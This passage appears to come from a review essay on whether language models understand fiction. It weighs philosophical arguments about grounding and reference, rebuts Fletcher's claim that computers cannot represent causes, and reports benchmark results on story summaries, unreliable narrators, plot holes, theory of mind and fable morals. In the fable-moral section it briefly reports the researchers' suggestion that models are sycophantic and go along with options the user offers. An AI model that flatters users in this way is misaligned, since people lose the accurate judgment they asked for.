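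Luke has never met Peano, and his one substantial belief about him is false, so his experience and knowledge can't explain why his word refers to the right man. Mandelkern and Linzen take their explanation from the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. Luke got the name from other people, who got it from others, in a chain that leads back to Peano. Similarly, someone who can't tell elms from beeches still means elms by "elm", because they use the word for whatever the experts use it for. The words in a model's training text also have a history of people using them to refer to things, whether or not the model has access to that history.

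Mandelkern and Linzen say they have no decisive argument. They leave open whether a model belongs to the community of speakers, and whether it has even the minimal intention to use a word as others use it, an intention that small children have and ants don't. They also ask only whether a model's words refer, not whether the model knows what they mean, so their reply helps less with stories than it seems to. Luke can refer to Peano while knowing very little about him. In the same way, a reader who knew that little about pride could refer to it and still miss the point of *Pride and Prejudice*.

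*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that models' words don't even refer to anything, because words have a literal meaning only if the speaker has certain intentions, and models can't have them. "A bat is stuck in the window" may be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Suppose Sita says it because she thinks she has seen the animal, when everyone else can see a cricket bat. Most people would judge that she has said something false, so the meaning depends on what she had in mind and not on the most natural interpretation. Borrowing a meaning from other speakers would work only in unusual cases, such as when Sita repeats a sentence without knowing which kind of bat its author meant.

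Piantadosi and Hill offer a possible answer. They count a sentence as having a kind of intent behind it when it comes from an internal state with the right conceptual role. A model represents "bat" differently in a passage about caves and in a passage about cricket, and this difference affects what it writes next. It's unclear whether such a state counts as an intention, but it does some of what an intention does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can get true beliefs, even knowledge, from what models produce. A reader could therefore learn something from a moral that a model wrote under a fable, even if the model meant nothing by it.

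### Training that depends on the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière go further and argue that some models' internal states are about the world. For a state to be about something, it must carry information about that thing, and it must be there because carrying that information helped the system succeed. States learned from text can meet the first condition because people who live in the world wrote the text. The information reaches the model indirectly, as most people's knowledge of uranium does.

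For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning. In a post about the final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they explain that training a chatbot to answer accurately preserves the internal states that help it give true answers, and which answers are true depends on the world. They suggest more tentatively that prediction alone may sometimes be enough. A network trained only to predict legal moves in a board game can develop an internal record of the board that affects its predictions.

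Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think cameras would solve the problem. They imagine recording everything people see, hear and do over a lifetime, and training a model to predict the next moment of the recording. The model would have far more information than a text-only model, but it would still be predicting records of other people's contact with the world. On this view, a model isn't grounded just because it learns from pictures as well as text.

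Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that a grounded system understands language or has a mind, and they add in their post that a model's internal states may not match human concepts. In a comment under the post, Wolfgang Stegemann objects that a thermometer tracks temperature without understanding it. This doesn't refute their claim, but it shows how far their conclusion is from the grasp of a story, because a thermometer, which someone built to carry information about temperature, arguably comes close to meeting both conditions. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that they have picked out the right kind of grounding but considers the problem unsolved.

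The argument from fine-tuning is also weaker for stories than for facts. An answer about uranium is right or wrong whatever the raters think, and a careful rater can check it. When raters score a model's account of the moral of a fable about ingratitude, the scores connect the model only to the raters' opinions of ingratitude, which may be unsound.

Researchers have not agreed on any of this. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers accepted that a text-only model could understand language in some non-trivial sense. It also reports Ellie Pavlick's view that thought experiments alone can't settle the question, so researchers need to study what models represent internally. That seems right for the dispute about conceptual roles, since researchers can look for those roles inside a model. It is less clear what they could find there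 that would persuade someone who shares Searle's intuition.

### Reference in fiction

No reader has met Elizabeth Bennet, so a language model's not having met her is no objection to it either. Bender and Koller's definition of meaning allows for fiction, because they say that what a speaker wants to convey may concern a purely hypothetical world.

In "The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse" (1975), Searle argues that novelists pretend to make assertions. Someone who tells a neighbour that a Mr Bingley has rented Netherfield Park is committed to its truth, and ought to believe it and have some evidence. Jane Austen takes on none of these commitments when she writes the same thing. She isn't lying, because she isn't trying to deceive anyone. By pretending to refer to a Mr Bingley, she creates a character whom readers can then actually refer to. Novelists can also refer to real places, as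 Austen does when she mentions London or Derbyshire.

Searle also holds that nothing in the wording of a text makes it fiction. The same sentence could appear in a novel or in a letter, and only the author's intention makes the difference. A system that has only text can't observe that intention, but other text may offer clues to it. Suppose A sends B a made-up story about a bear while the octopus is listening. The octopus can't tell from A's words alone that there is no bear. But B will ask what happened next if he takes it for a story, and whether she is safe if he takes it for news, so the octopus could learn to expect the right kind of reply. A model has more clues, since novels often come with title pages and people write reviews of them. Someone who agrees with Bender and Koller will still deny that picking up these clues amounts to knowing that the author is pretending.

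Searle thinks that authors can use pretended assertions to convey a message they seriously mean, such as a lesson, and that this message is usually not in the text, except in children's stories that end with "and the moral of the story is". Readers of most novels therefore have to work out the message from what the author pretends to assert. A model has the same text, and for a famous novel it also has many readers' accounts of what they concluded.

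The literary historian Catherine Gallagher explains how stories about invented people came to be about real ones. According to *Nobody's Story* (1994) and her later essay "The Rise of Fictionality", English readers in the early eighteenth century tended to assume that a story about private lives was either true or a disguised attack on someone. Delarivier Manley's *The New Atalantis* (1709) attacked prominent politicians and courtiers in this way, and the authorities arrested her for it. By the 1740s, novelists were giving their characters ordinary names and insisting that they were nobody in particular. Henry Fielding wrote in *Joseph Andrews* that he described "not men, but manners; not an individual, but a species". The lawyer in his novel can stand for many real lawyers because he isn't any particular one.

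If Gallagher is right, a reader of *Pride and Prejudice* needs to know about proud people, money and courtship, and readers have experience of all three. They imagine Elizabeth by combining things they have encountered, as Harnad's learner forms the idea of a zebra by combining horses and stripes. The objection from missing grounding is strongest here, because a text-only model has a description of how the parts combine but has never encountered the parts themselves.

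How much it matters that a system has met only words depends on which part of a story it has to understand. When Mr Collins proposes in *Pride and Prejudice*, he reminds Elizabeth that all she can expect is £1,000 at 4 per cent after her mother's death, which comes to £40 a year. Darcy has £10,000 a year. Her father's estate is entailed, which means that it must pass to a male heir, in this case Mr Collins. Almost no living reader has come across an entail outside a book, but anyone who can follow the rules and do the sum can see what Elizabeth risks by refusing him. Text is enough for that, though it may not be enough to know what it is like to lie awake worrying about money.

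Pride is a harder case. Elizabeth's sister Mary says that pride is about our opinion of ourselves and vanity is about what we want others to think of us. A reader can learn this distinction from the page and apply it to Elizabeth, who admits after reading Darcy's letter that "vanity, not love, has been my folly". But the lesson also depends on how much Darcy's insult stings and how pleasant Wickham's attention is. Knowing that people resent insults is different from having resented one. Judging how much of that difference text can make up requires evidence about emotional concepts.

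Grounding in the world may be necessary for some of what a good reader gets from Austen, but Mary Bennet shows that it isn't enough. She has spent her whole life among proud and vain people, yet she understands her family badly. When Lydia runs off with Wickham, Mary responds with a maxim about female virtue that comforts nobody.

The arguments about missing grounding therefore give good reason to doubt that a text-only model knows what it is like to be slighted, but much weaker reason to doubt that it can work out why Elizabeth took a risk in refusing Mr Collins, or why the crane should have stayed away from the wolf. The claim that computers cannot reason about causes would also cast doubt on whether the model can work these things out, but that is a separate objection.

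### Text and voice

John Cayley, a poet who has worked with computers for decades, thinks that digitised text leaves out part of language. In his 2024 essay *Literature*, he argues that although literature is both text and language, it doesn't follow that text is language. People who equate the two will also accept that whatever a model produces is language, simply because it is text.

Cayley thinks readers turn text into language by voicing it, usually silently. He borrows this idea from the critic Garrett Stewart and illustrates it with Russell Hoban's novel *Riddley Walker* (1980), whose narrator writes in a battered English of the distant future. "Parbly" is "probably", and to "comb the nations" of something is to work out its combinations. Most people have to hear these phrases in their heads to understand them. Cayley says that models learn from standard, corrected text, which he calls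 "orthotext", and will tend to produce it. He thinks a book like *Riddley Walker* would hardly affect them.

He ran no tests of this. He says the answers seem "intuitively obvious" and that any results would soon be out of date. He is probably right that one strange novel makes little difference among trillions of tokens, and that models tend towards standard spelling unless someone asks for something else. But nothing in the training procedure requires correct spelling. The software can break an unfamiliar word like "parbly" into smaller pieces, and text from the internet contains plenty of misspelling, slang and dialect. A model that tends to write standard English may still be able to read other kinds. Anyone could check by giving a current model a newly written page in Riddley's style and asking what it means.

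Cayley's deeper claim, which doesn't depend on spelling, is that voice belongs to people with bodies who address one another in a shared world. He counts sign languages as having voice, so his point isn't simply about sound. He also suspects, as a personal view, that language may not be computable at all. Some models now learn from recorded speech, so the objection that models have only written text doesn't apply to them, but the objection about bodies still does.

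The loss of voice probably matters little for Aesop, whose morals have survived translation and paraphrase for centuries. It could matter more for Austen, because so much depends on her tone. She opens *Pride and Prejudice* by declaring it a universal truth that a rich single man must be in want of a wife. Someone who misses the joke will take this for Austen's own opinion. But generations of silent readers have got the joke from the printed page, which has no mark for irony. Austen helps them in the next sentence by attributing the belief to the neighbours, who regard such a man as the rightful property of one of their daughters, however little they know about his feelings.

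## How well do models follow plot, causes and subtext?

Most lessons from stories depend on causes. In the fable of the wolf and the crane, the crane goes unpaid because she helped a wolf. A reader who thought she went unpaid because she botched the operation would draw a different moral. Angus Fletcher, a Shakespeare scholar who also works in neuroscience, argues that computers can't follow causes at all. If he is right, we can conclude without experiments that a language model can't follow even the plot of a fable.

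### Fletcher's argument

Fletcher made his case in the journal *Narrative* in 2021, in an article whose title promised "a logical proof", and in a magazine version, Nautilus' *Why Computers Will Never Write Good Novels*. It goes roughly like this:

1. A computer's processor does all its work by combining three logical operations: AND, OR and NOT.
2. These operations amount to equations of the form "A equals Z", which mean the same thing backwards.
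3. "A causes Z" means something different backwards, so a computer can't think it. The closest it can get is "if A, then Z", which records only that two things go together.
4. Neurons fire in one direction. When neuron A connects to neuron Z, that one-way link is the brain thinking "A causes Z".
5. Literature runs on chains of cause and effect, which make up its plots, its characters' motives and even its narrators' voices.
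6. So people can read and write literature, and computers never will.

To illustrate the third step, Fletcher imagines a man called Bob who buys toothpaste and a toothbrush. Bob buys both because he wants clean teeth, not because buying the toothpaste makes him buy the toothbrush. Fletcher says a computer can't tell these two explanations apart.

Fletcher treats brains as machines, and he accepts that some future technology not based on electronics might handle narrative. He still held his view of computers in May 2025, when *Angus Fletcher* (Danaylov, 2025) introduced an interview with him on why AI will never replace human "storythinking".

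Jon Chun and Katherine Elkins, who use computers to study the emotional shapes of stories, responded in the same journal a year later. Chun and Elkins (2022) open with the question of whether AI will ever be able to read or write literature, and with Fletcher's answer that it won't. In *Can We Fall in Love with AI Fiction?*, Elkins (2026) gives three reasons why current models struggle to write fiction. The first is a difficulty that resembles the one Fletcher raised, with "narrative causation", her name for a kind of plot logic. Her claim is narrower than Fletcher's, though. It is about writing, and plenty of people who can follow a detective story couldn't write one. It is also limited to current designs, while Fletcher's covers every computer that anyone could build from logic gates.

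William Benzon has worked on computers and literature since the 1970s. In 1976 he and David Hays imagined a system called Prospero that could read a Shakespeare play, and he privately expected it to exist within about 20 years. In *Can computers do narrative?* (2022), Benzon sees little prospect of it soon, but he still doesn't side with Fletcher. He thinks the argument between the two sides is pointless because nobody understands narrative well enough, in neurons or in computation, to say where the boundary lies. He is probably right about how little anyone understands, but Fletcher offers a proof, which can fail at a particular step even if the larger question stays open.

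### Can logic gates represent a cause?

The second premise is false. An AND gate takes two signals and puts out a 1 only if both are 1. If it puts out a 0, any of three pairs of signals could have gone in, so the operation doesn't run backwards. People can write the gate's equation either way round, but they can do the same with a neuron's equation.

The fourth premise fails too, because one event can come before another without causing it, as a barometer's fall comes before a storm. A brain that treated every one-way sequence as causal would constantly make this mistake. And if one-way signals were enough for causal thought, a language model would already be capable of it, since its network passes signals from input to output.

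A representation doesn't generally have to resemble what it represents. For example, a flat map can show a steep hill. Yet both premises rest on the assumption that a machine can represent causes only if its parts resemble causes.

Bob's shopping shows how a computer can represent the difference that Fletcher says it can't. Suppose half of all shoppers want clean teeth. Those who do have a 0.8 chance of buying toothpaste and a separate 0.8 chance of buying a toothbrush, while for everyone else both chances are 0.2. Among shoppers who bought toothpaste, 80% want clean teeth, so the proportion who also buy a toothbrush is

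$$P(\text{brush} \mid \text{paste}) = 0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68.$$

Now suppose the shop puts a free tube of toothpaste in every basket. Everyone has toothpaste, but no more people want clean teeth than before, so

$$P(\text{brush} \mid do(\text{paste})) = 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.50.$$

Half of all shoppers were going to buy a toothbrush anyway, so the free toothpaste has no effect. Computer scientist Judea Pearl's "do" notation marks the difference between seeing something happen and making it happen. An ordinary laptop, built entirely from logic gates, can calculate both figures.

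Free software can run Pearl's calculus. Fletcher calls the calculus brilliant but says in Nautilus that it can't run on a computer, because human brains have to perform some of its core functions. He has a point about one step. Someone usually has to tell the program that wanting clean teeth leads to buying toothbrushes, because the sales records alone don't show which way the influence goes. That difficulty is about how a machine learns causes, not about its logic gates. People also learn many causes by being told about them, and a language model's training text is full of such explanations, such as Elizabeth's reasons for refusing Mr Collins in Pride and Prejudice.

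The fifth premise seems broadly right, at least for stories with plots. But it can't support the conclusion without the second and third, so Fletcher hasn't shown that computers can't read. His description of their writing as "word soups" without coherent plots is also badly out of date. Still, these objections don't show that any language model follows the causes in a story, which researchers have had to test.

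### Summaries judged by the people who wrote the stories

*Reading Subtext* (Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), from Columbia University, is one of the most careful tests of how well models understand stories. To get stories that no model had seen, the researchers recruited nine skilled writers, eight of them with writing degrees, who contributed 25 stories they had never put online. The researchers asked GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B to summarise each story in about 400 words, and the writers judged the summaries of their own work. The team used the models in December 2023 and January 2024, so the results describe older models.

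The team checked that the stories were unfamiliar by measuring their perplexity, which is $e^L$, where $L$ is the model's average loss per token. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step. A small version of Llama 2 had a perplexity of 1.3 on the first chapter of *Pride and Prejudice*, which means it had nearly memorized the chapter. Its perplexity on the new stories ranged from 9.2 to 21.6.

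The writers rated each summary from 1 to 4 on several qualities, including faithfulness to the story and correct analysis of its themes. Seven of the nine also marked individual mistakes.

| | GPT-4 | Claude 2.1 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full marks for faithfulness | 44% | 30% | 8% |
| Full marks for analysis | 56% | 43% | 20% |
| Mistakes about what a character did | 5 | 6 | 28 |
| Mistakes about what a character felt | 5 | 8 | 10 |
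| Mistakes about causes | 2 | 9 | 4 |
| All mistakes of faithfulness | 16 | 26 | 62 |

Subbiah and colleagues conclude that all three models made faithfulness mistakes in more than half of their summaries. This is slightly too harsh on GPT-4, because a summary could miss full marks without stating anything false. A rating of 3 meant that the summary was mostly accurate but some details weren't clear. Llama was also at a disadvantage because it couldn't take in a long story at once. It had to summarise longer stories in pieces and then summarise the summaries, which sometimes merged two characters or split one in two.

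The mistakes don't fit Fletcher's theory very well. If computers couldn't represent causes, mistakes about causes should dominate for every model. They were Claude's most common kind, but they made up only 15 of the 104 faithfulness mistakes overall. The true share may be higher, because a mistake about what a character felt can also involve misunderstanding why she acted. Even so, GPT-4 got causes right far more often than we would expect if it couldn't represent them.

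The models had more trouble with what the stories left unsaid. One story ends with its narrator on a mountain, and the line "The cold settled into me" is meant to imply that the narrator dies. One model wrote that the narrator had decided to stay at the summit. In another story, the narrator blushes after noticing that a man called Arkady looks nice, but Claude missed the attraction. One writer said that a Claude summary included everything in the text but got the subtext wrong or left it out. The models also added interpretations that the stories didn't support. The writers marked 104 of these, 70 of them in Llama's summaries.

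The best summaries impressed the writers whose stories they covered. One writer said a summary contained analysis that "even I—the writer—hadn't done". The stories were unpublished, so the model can't have copied this analysis from a study guide. This is the study's strongest evidence that the models sometimes worked out what a story was about.

In *Can AI Understand Literature?*, a Columbia news article about the work, Young (2026) quotes Subbiah as saying that even the best model is "essentially a coin flip" for any given story. The comparison is misleading because guessing would get half of all yes-or-no questions right, but nobody writes a faithful summary of an unknown story by luck. Subbiah also says that a trained human analyst would be consistently good, which is plausible, but the experiment included no human summaries for comparison. Young adds that the models struggled with nonlinear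 stories, although the published scores show that GPT-4 and Claude did better on stories with flashbacks than on stories told in order. Writing in March 2026, Young still calls GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 state-of-the-art and gives no results for newer models, so the article can't show whether they handle subtext any better.

Subbiah and colleagues also had GPT-4 and Claude rate the summaries, but the models' ratings were poor substitutes for the writers' ratings. Claude gave full marks for faithfulness to 85% of the summaries, while the writers gave full marks to 27%. Any test of literary understanding that uses a model to grade answers may have the same problem.

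### A narrator who shouldn't be trusted

Ten of the 25 stories had unreliable narrators, whose accounts the reader is supposed to see through. All three models scored lower on these, though the differences were small. GPT-4 averaged 3.28 out of 4, compared with 3.45 on stories with reliable narrators.

One of these narrators calls himself practical and logical, then says "there are two kinds of people in the world, me and my brother Jack". He says he wants a small, normal life. Later he meets a girl and says she is just like him and loves travelling. In GPT-4's summary, they both want a simple life.

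GPT-4's answer follows from the narrator's claims that he wants a simple life and that the girl is just like him, and so wants one too. But a logical person wouldn't divide the world into himself and his brother, so the reader already has reason to doubt the narrator's descriptions of people. All he reports about the girl herself is that she loves travelling, which hardly suggests a small, normal life. A careful reader will conclude that he sees what he wants to see, and may suspect that he doesn't want a simple life either. That conclusion is close to the story's lesson, and GPT-4 missed it by accepting his account, a mistake similar to Elizabeth Bennet's with Wickham.

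*Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether six models could identify unreliable narrators, with and without extra training. Experts labelled first-person accounts for several forms of unreliability. A narrator might give himself away in his own words, contradict other people's accounts, or resemble a type that readers know from elsewhere. The researchers describe the task as very difficult. They also asked whether models that learn to spot unreliable narrators in fiction can do the same in ordinary writing. This is a good test of transfer, since readers of *Pride and Prejudice* might hope to get better at recognising people like Wickham in real life.

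### Who died, and who did it?

*Llamas Don't Understand Fiction* (Graciotti, Pannach and colleagues, November 2025) tested only whether models get a story's events right, not whether they catch hints. An expert listed the 246 deaths in 59 pieces of fan fiction based on Greek myths. For each death, a model had to name the victim, the killer and the method, as in "Medusa, Perseus, beheading". The models were Llama 3.1 70B and a version of Llama further trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

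At best, the models got 25% of the deaths completely right. The researchers also scored victims, killers and methods separately using $F_1$, which combines two proportions. Precision, $P$, is the share of the model's answers that are right, and recall, $R$, is the share of the true answers that it finds. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Llama's best result for identifying victims had a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.44, for an $F_1$ of 0.58. It was usually right when it named a victim, but it missed more than half of the victims. The best average $F_1$ across victims, killers and methods was 0.45, which Llama reached by first writing a summary focused on deaths. It did worse when it worked directly from the story.

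The models had the most trouble with dialogue. Given the full stories, Llama got 27% of the deaths reported by the narrator completely right, but none of the 38 that characters mentioned in dialogue. Both models missed even deaths that a character stated plainly, though some caution about dialogue is sensible because characters can lie.

Llama also reported a death that wasn't in the story. Asked to summarise a piece about Agamemnon and Cassandra, it wrote that Clytemnestra killed Agamemnon to avenge their daughter Iphigenia, and then listed Iphigenia among the dead. Her death comes from the myth. That background would be useful to a reader of the *Oresteia*, but it can lead to errors about fan fiction, whose authors often change the plot. It could do the same with any retelling that gives an old story a new lesson.

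The paper's title overstates what the experiment shows. To protect the fans' work, Graciotti and colleagues chose models they could run on their own computers, and these weren't the strongest available even then. They also asked the models to list every death, including those of nameless villagers. An ordinary reader making such a list after one reading would probably leave some out, though the researchers don't report how many. The study shows that these two models were unreliable at indexing stories, a much smaller failing than not understanding fiction.

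### Plot holes

Finding a contradiction in a story requires a reader to remember what it established earlier and work out what follows. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, tested this with continuity errors. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of statements that are true in a story $f$. A statement $\phi_e$ in the set is a continuity error if the others imply that it is false:

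$$\text{True}(f, \mathcal{F} \setminus \{\phi_e\}) \implies \text{True}(f, \neg\phi_e).$$

Suppose an editor gave *Pride and Prejudice* a new last chapter in which Elizabeth inherits her father's estate. Earlier chapters establish that the estate can pass only to a man. Elizabeth is a woman, so she can't inherit it, and the new chapter contains an error. But the definition also allows the statement about male heirs to be the error, because if Elizabeth is a woman and does inherit, the estate can pass to a woman. Logic shows that the two statements clash, but the reader has to decide which one to give up. Readers also use knowledge that isn't on the page, such as what an entail is, and a charitable reader might suppose that somebody broke the entail without Austen mentioning it.

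Ahuja and colleagues tested whether models can spot contradictions in stories. To create the contradictions, they had GPT-4o pick out a fact from the first act of an old short story and GPT-4-turbo rewrite the whole story as if that fact were false. Then they joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. People checked the results and accepted about 70% of them. The final set has 207 flawed stories and 207 unaltered ones, averaging 731 words. Models had to say whether a story contained an error and, if so, identify the contradictory sentences.

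Most of the leading models of early 2025 struggled, including GPT-4o and o3-mini. On a second set of stories, averaging about 2,700 words, almost all the models did little better than chance at telling whether a story contained any error. Letting o1 and o3-mini reason for longer didn't help and sometimes made their results worse. This is surprising, because it seems that extra reasoning should help a model check statements against one another.

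Nine English majors judged 50 of the short stories to provide a human baseline. They didn't attempt the longer stories, where the models did worst, so the study doesn't measure how far people would have outperformed the models on those. People miss plot holes too, and many enjoy a film for years before someone points one out.

Ahuja and colleagues then used their best detector on summaries and modern adaptations of stories that models had written. It found over 50% more plot holes in the summaries than in the original stories, and over 100% more in the adaptations. Some of these may be false alarms, since the detector makes mistakes, but the result is consistent with the Columbia writers' complaints about summaries that changed what happened.

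The results so far on subtext, unreliable narrators, deaths and plot holes all come from models released before mid-2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, so newer ones may not fail in the same ways, but someone would have to repeat the tests to find out which failures remain. The tests using the Columbia stories would be the best to repeat first, provided the stories have stayed out of training data.

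### Whole novels

Llama 2 struggled partly because it could take in little text at once. Many current models can take in an entire novel, and researchers now write tests of that length. *SagaScale* (2026) uses English novels that average more than 250,000 tokens, considerably longer than *Pride and Prejudice*. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an older test, NovelQA, which has 2,305 questions by literary experts about 89 novels. Some ask about a single detail, while others require the reader to combine several passages or explain what something means. According to *Storyline Trees* (2026), a test called DetectiveQA focuses on clues, motives and timelines in mysteries. Because a detective story is largely about working out who caused what, DetectiveQA tests causal understanding more directly than most tests do.

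A model that can take in a whole novel may still fail to connect its parts. *NovelHopQA* (2025) tests this with questions that need up to four linked steps, drawn from 83 Project Gutenberg novels. A question of this kind about *Pride and Prejudice* might be who paid for the marriage of the youngest sister of the woman who turned down Mr Collins. Answering it means linking Mr Collins to Elizabeth, Elizabeth to Lydia, and Lydia's marriage to Darcy, who secretly paid Wickham to marry her. *NovelHopQA* also tests models on just the passages behind each question, which helps to distinguish a model that couldn't find the relevant passages from one that found them but couldn't put them together.

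However, a model could answer the question about Lydia's marriage from memory, a problem old novels share with old fables. New novels avoid this problem only until people start discussing them online. A high score on a famous novel is therefore weak evidence that a model can follow a plot, though a low score would still be strong evidence that it can't.

### What characters believe

Following a plot also means keeping track of what each character knows. Psychologists test this in young children with a short story, which *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) summarises. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The child is then asked where Sally will look when she comes back. A child who says "in the box" has given the marble's real location and ignored what Sally believes. In harder versions, the question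 is what Anne thinks Sally thinks.

Models have improved at the standard form of this task. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) reports that one version of GPT-3.5 answered 93% of false-belief questions correctly, about the level of a nine-year-old. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 later matched adults on such questions and outperformed them on irony and other non-literal remarks. On ToMBench, a broader set of questions about mental states, people scored 85.4% and GPT-4 scored about ten points lower.

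These successes were fragile. In 2023 Tomer Ullman made small changes to the stories so that the character no longer had a false belief, and models often answered as if nothing had changed. An equivalent change to Sally's story would let her watch Anne through a glass door. A model that still answers that Sally will look in the basket has recognised the famous puzzle but failed to account for the glass. *Understanding Large Language Models* also describes later work that traces many such errors to a poor grasp of the physical situation rather than an inability to represent beliefs. On that explanation, the model can represent that people act on what they have seen but doesn't infer that Sally can see through glass.

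Getachew and Saparov (2025), in *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, wrote software that generates new stories, so that no model could have seen them, and asked matching questions about characters' minds and the state of the world. Most models did better on the questions about the world. This result is compatible with the earlier finding, despite the apparent conflict, because tracking where a marble is doesn't require tracking who can see it. Models had the most trouble with questions about characters' goals, and larger models weren't always better. Trouble with goals matters more for fiction than trouble tracking objects, since readers spend much of *Pride and Prejudice* trying to work out what Wickham and Darcy want.

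Researchers were still working on how models handle false beliefs in August 2026. *PICTURE* (2026) proposes a way of prompting models that makes a character's lack of knowledge explicit. It uses three sets of questions. The largest has 1,540 questions about conversations that someone leaves and later rejoins, so the model has to track what that person missed. These conversations are closer to a novel than the story of Sally's marble is, because characters in novels often miss part of a conversation.

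In all of these stories, the reader still knows the truth, including where the marble is, and only Sally is mistaken. A first-time reader of *Pride and Prejudice* who trusts Wickham is mistaken too, until Darcy's letter arrives. To test this, a researcher could give a model an unpublished novel with a similar plot, stop halfway to ask what it thinks of the charming officer, and ask again after the letter that exposes him. A model that distrusted him from the start might be a better judge of character than Elizabeth, or it might only be repeating a pattern from its training text, where charming officers often turn out to be dishonest.

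## Can models find the moral of a story and apply it to a new case?

A model that keeps track of who cheated whom may still draw the wrong lesson from the story. Most tests of whether models can find a lesson use fables, because fables are short and usually come with a stated moral that researchers can use as the correct answer. Testing whether a model can apply a lesson to a new case is harder. Researchers have mostly studied this by asking models which of two stories is more like a third.

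### Five morals for every fable

For MORABLES, the test that includes the wolf and the crane, Marcuzzo and colleagues collected 709 fables, mostly by Aesop or in his style. The morals come from the original authors or from later translators and editors. A model reads a fable and picks one of five morals. Four of these are distractors, wrong answers written to look right, and each kind is bait for a different shortcut:

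- The similar-character moral belongs to another fable with the same or similar animals.
- The trait-injected moral also comes from another fable, but with added adjectives that describe the characters in this one.
- The feature-based moral is one that GPT-4o wrote from a list of the characters' traits, without seeing the fable.
- The partial-story moral is one that GPT-4o wrote from the first tenth of the fable, which usually means its first sentence.

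One distractor for the wolf and the crane is "Unity is mankind's greatest good, while ungrateful dissension is a brave and slavish thing". Hardly anyone would choose it. "Desperation can turn foes into allies" is much more plausible, and is probably the partial-story moral. It fits the opening, where a wolf in pain looks for help, but no longer fits once he refuses to pay.

Marcuzzo and colleagues tested eleven models, none newer than February 2025. They also ran two variants of the test. In one, the model gets one moral at a time and labels it true or false as the moral of the fable. In the other, "None of the other options" replaces the correct moral, so the model should reject all four distractors.

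| Model | Choosing among five (%) | True or false (%) | "None of the other options" (%) | Wrong picks in the "none" test that the model had called false (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.8 | 82.2 | 17.3 | 38 |
| GPT-4o | 84.0 | 81.3 | 30.1 | 21 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80.7 | 76.0 | 29.3 | 16 |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 77.0 | 76.1 | 25.5 | 18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.6 | 77.9 | 12.5 | 30 |
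| DeepSeek V3 | 70.6 | 81.3 | 18.4 | 49 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 66.3 | 83.3 | 19.0 | 44 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 56.9 | 63.2 | 3.1 | 14 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 46.8 | 74.1 | 26.1 | 27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.0 | 63.4 | 14.7 | 45 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.4 | 31.7 | 6.5 | 1 |

Guessing would score 20% on the main test, so the best models did well. For nearly every model, the most common mistake was choosing the partial-story moral, which is based on how the fable begins, even though the point of a fable usually depends on how it ends. This mistake accounted for about half of GPT-4o's errors, and Mistral 7B chose the partial-story moral slightly more often than the correct answer.

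### When the right answer is missing

The true-or-false scores are less impressive than they look, because four out of five morals in that test are wrong and a program that always answered "false" would score 80%. GPT-4o scored about one point higher. It accepted 92% of the correct morals, but only 52% of the morals it accepted were correct, so it accepted an average of nearly one wrong moral per fable.

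Some of this may be reasonable, since a fable can support more than one moral. A reader could think that desperation turned the wolf and the crane into allies, at least until he had to pay her. But that ambiguity can't explain the results of the test with "None of the other options", where the best score was 30% and most of the models did worse than chance. Marcuzzo and colleagues found that when a model wrongly picked a distractor, it had often called that same moral false in the true-or-false test.

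This is the source of their finding that the best models contradict themselves in roughly 20% of cases, but the figure is a share of the wrong picks, not of all answers. For GPT-4o it was 21% of wrong picks, or about 15% of all the fables. The figure also doesn't fit all the best models, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored highest on the main test, contradicted itself in 38% of its wrong picks. A low figure isn't always a good sign. Mistral 7B hardly ever contradicted itself, but only because it called almost every moral true.

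A model can pick a moral from a list just by ranking the options, but to reject the whole list it has to judge whether even the best option is good enough. The models seem to be much better at ranking. Marcuzzo and colleagues suggest that the models may also tend to go along with whatever the user offers, which researchers call sycophancy. People taking exams can be wary of "none of the above" too, and the paper doesn't report how people do on this version.

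### Do reasoning models do better?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which might help them catch a moral that fits only the first sentence. Marcuzzo and colleagues conclude that these models don't close the gap, and that a model's size matters more than its reasoning. Those conclusions are stronger than their results support. They tested two reasoning models, once each, because of the cost. o3-mini, a small model, did poorly. DeepSeek R1 beat DeepSeek V3, which they treat as its non-reasoning counterpart, by more than six points on the main test. R1 also contradicted itself much less often, though it did worse on the true-or-false test.

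So reasoning probably helped DeepSeek somewhat, but it didn't make up for o3-mini's small size. One possible reason it didn't help more is that developers often train reasoning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code, and no program can check whether "Expect no reward for serving the wicked" is a fable's moral.

### Have the models seen the answers before?

The models' training data very likely included these fables and their morals, as Marcuzzo and colleagues acknowledge. The test's design adds to this problem, because the correct moral is usually a traditional one, while GPT-4o wrote two of the distractors and added odd adjectives to a third. A model that simply picked familiar sentences would therefore have to choose only between the correct moral and the similar-character one. But GPT-4o chose the similar-character moral for under 2% of the fables,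 so it was at least matching morals to the right fables. It could do that by understanding them or by remembering which moral goes with which fable.

In an early trial, Marcuzzo and colleagues had GPT-4o write an opposite for each real moral, much as "Dishonesty is the best policy" reverses the proverb about honesty, and asked models to choose between the two. GPT-4o picked the real moral 98% of the time with the fable and 90% without it. Most morals are sensible advice and their opposites aren't, so a model can often choose correctly from the answers alone. The researchers therefore left opposites out of the final test. They report the check without the fable only for the two-option version, but it would be worth running on all five options too.

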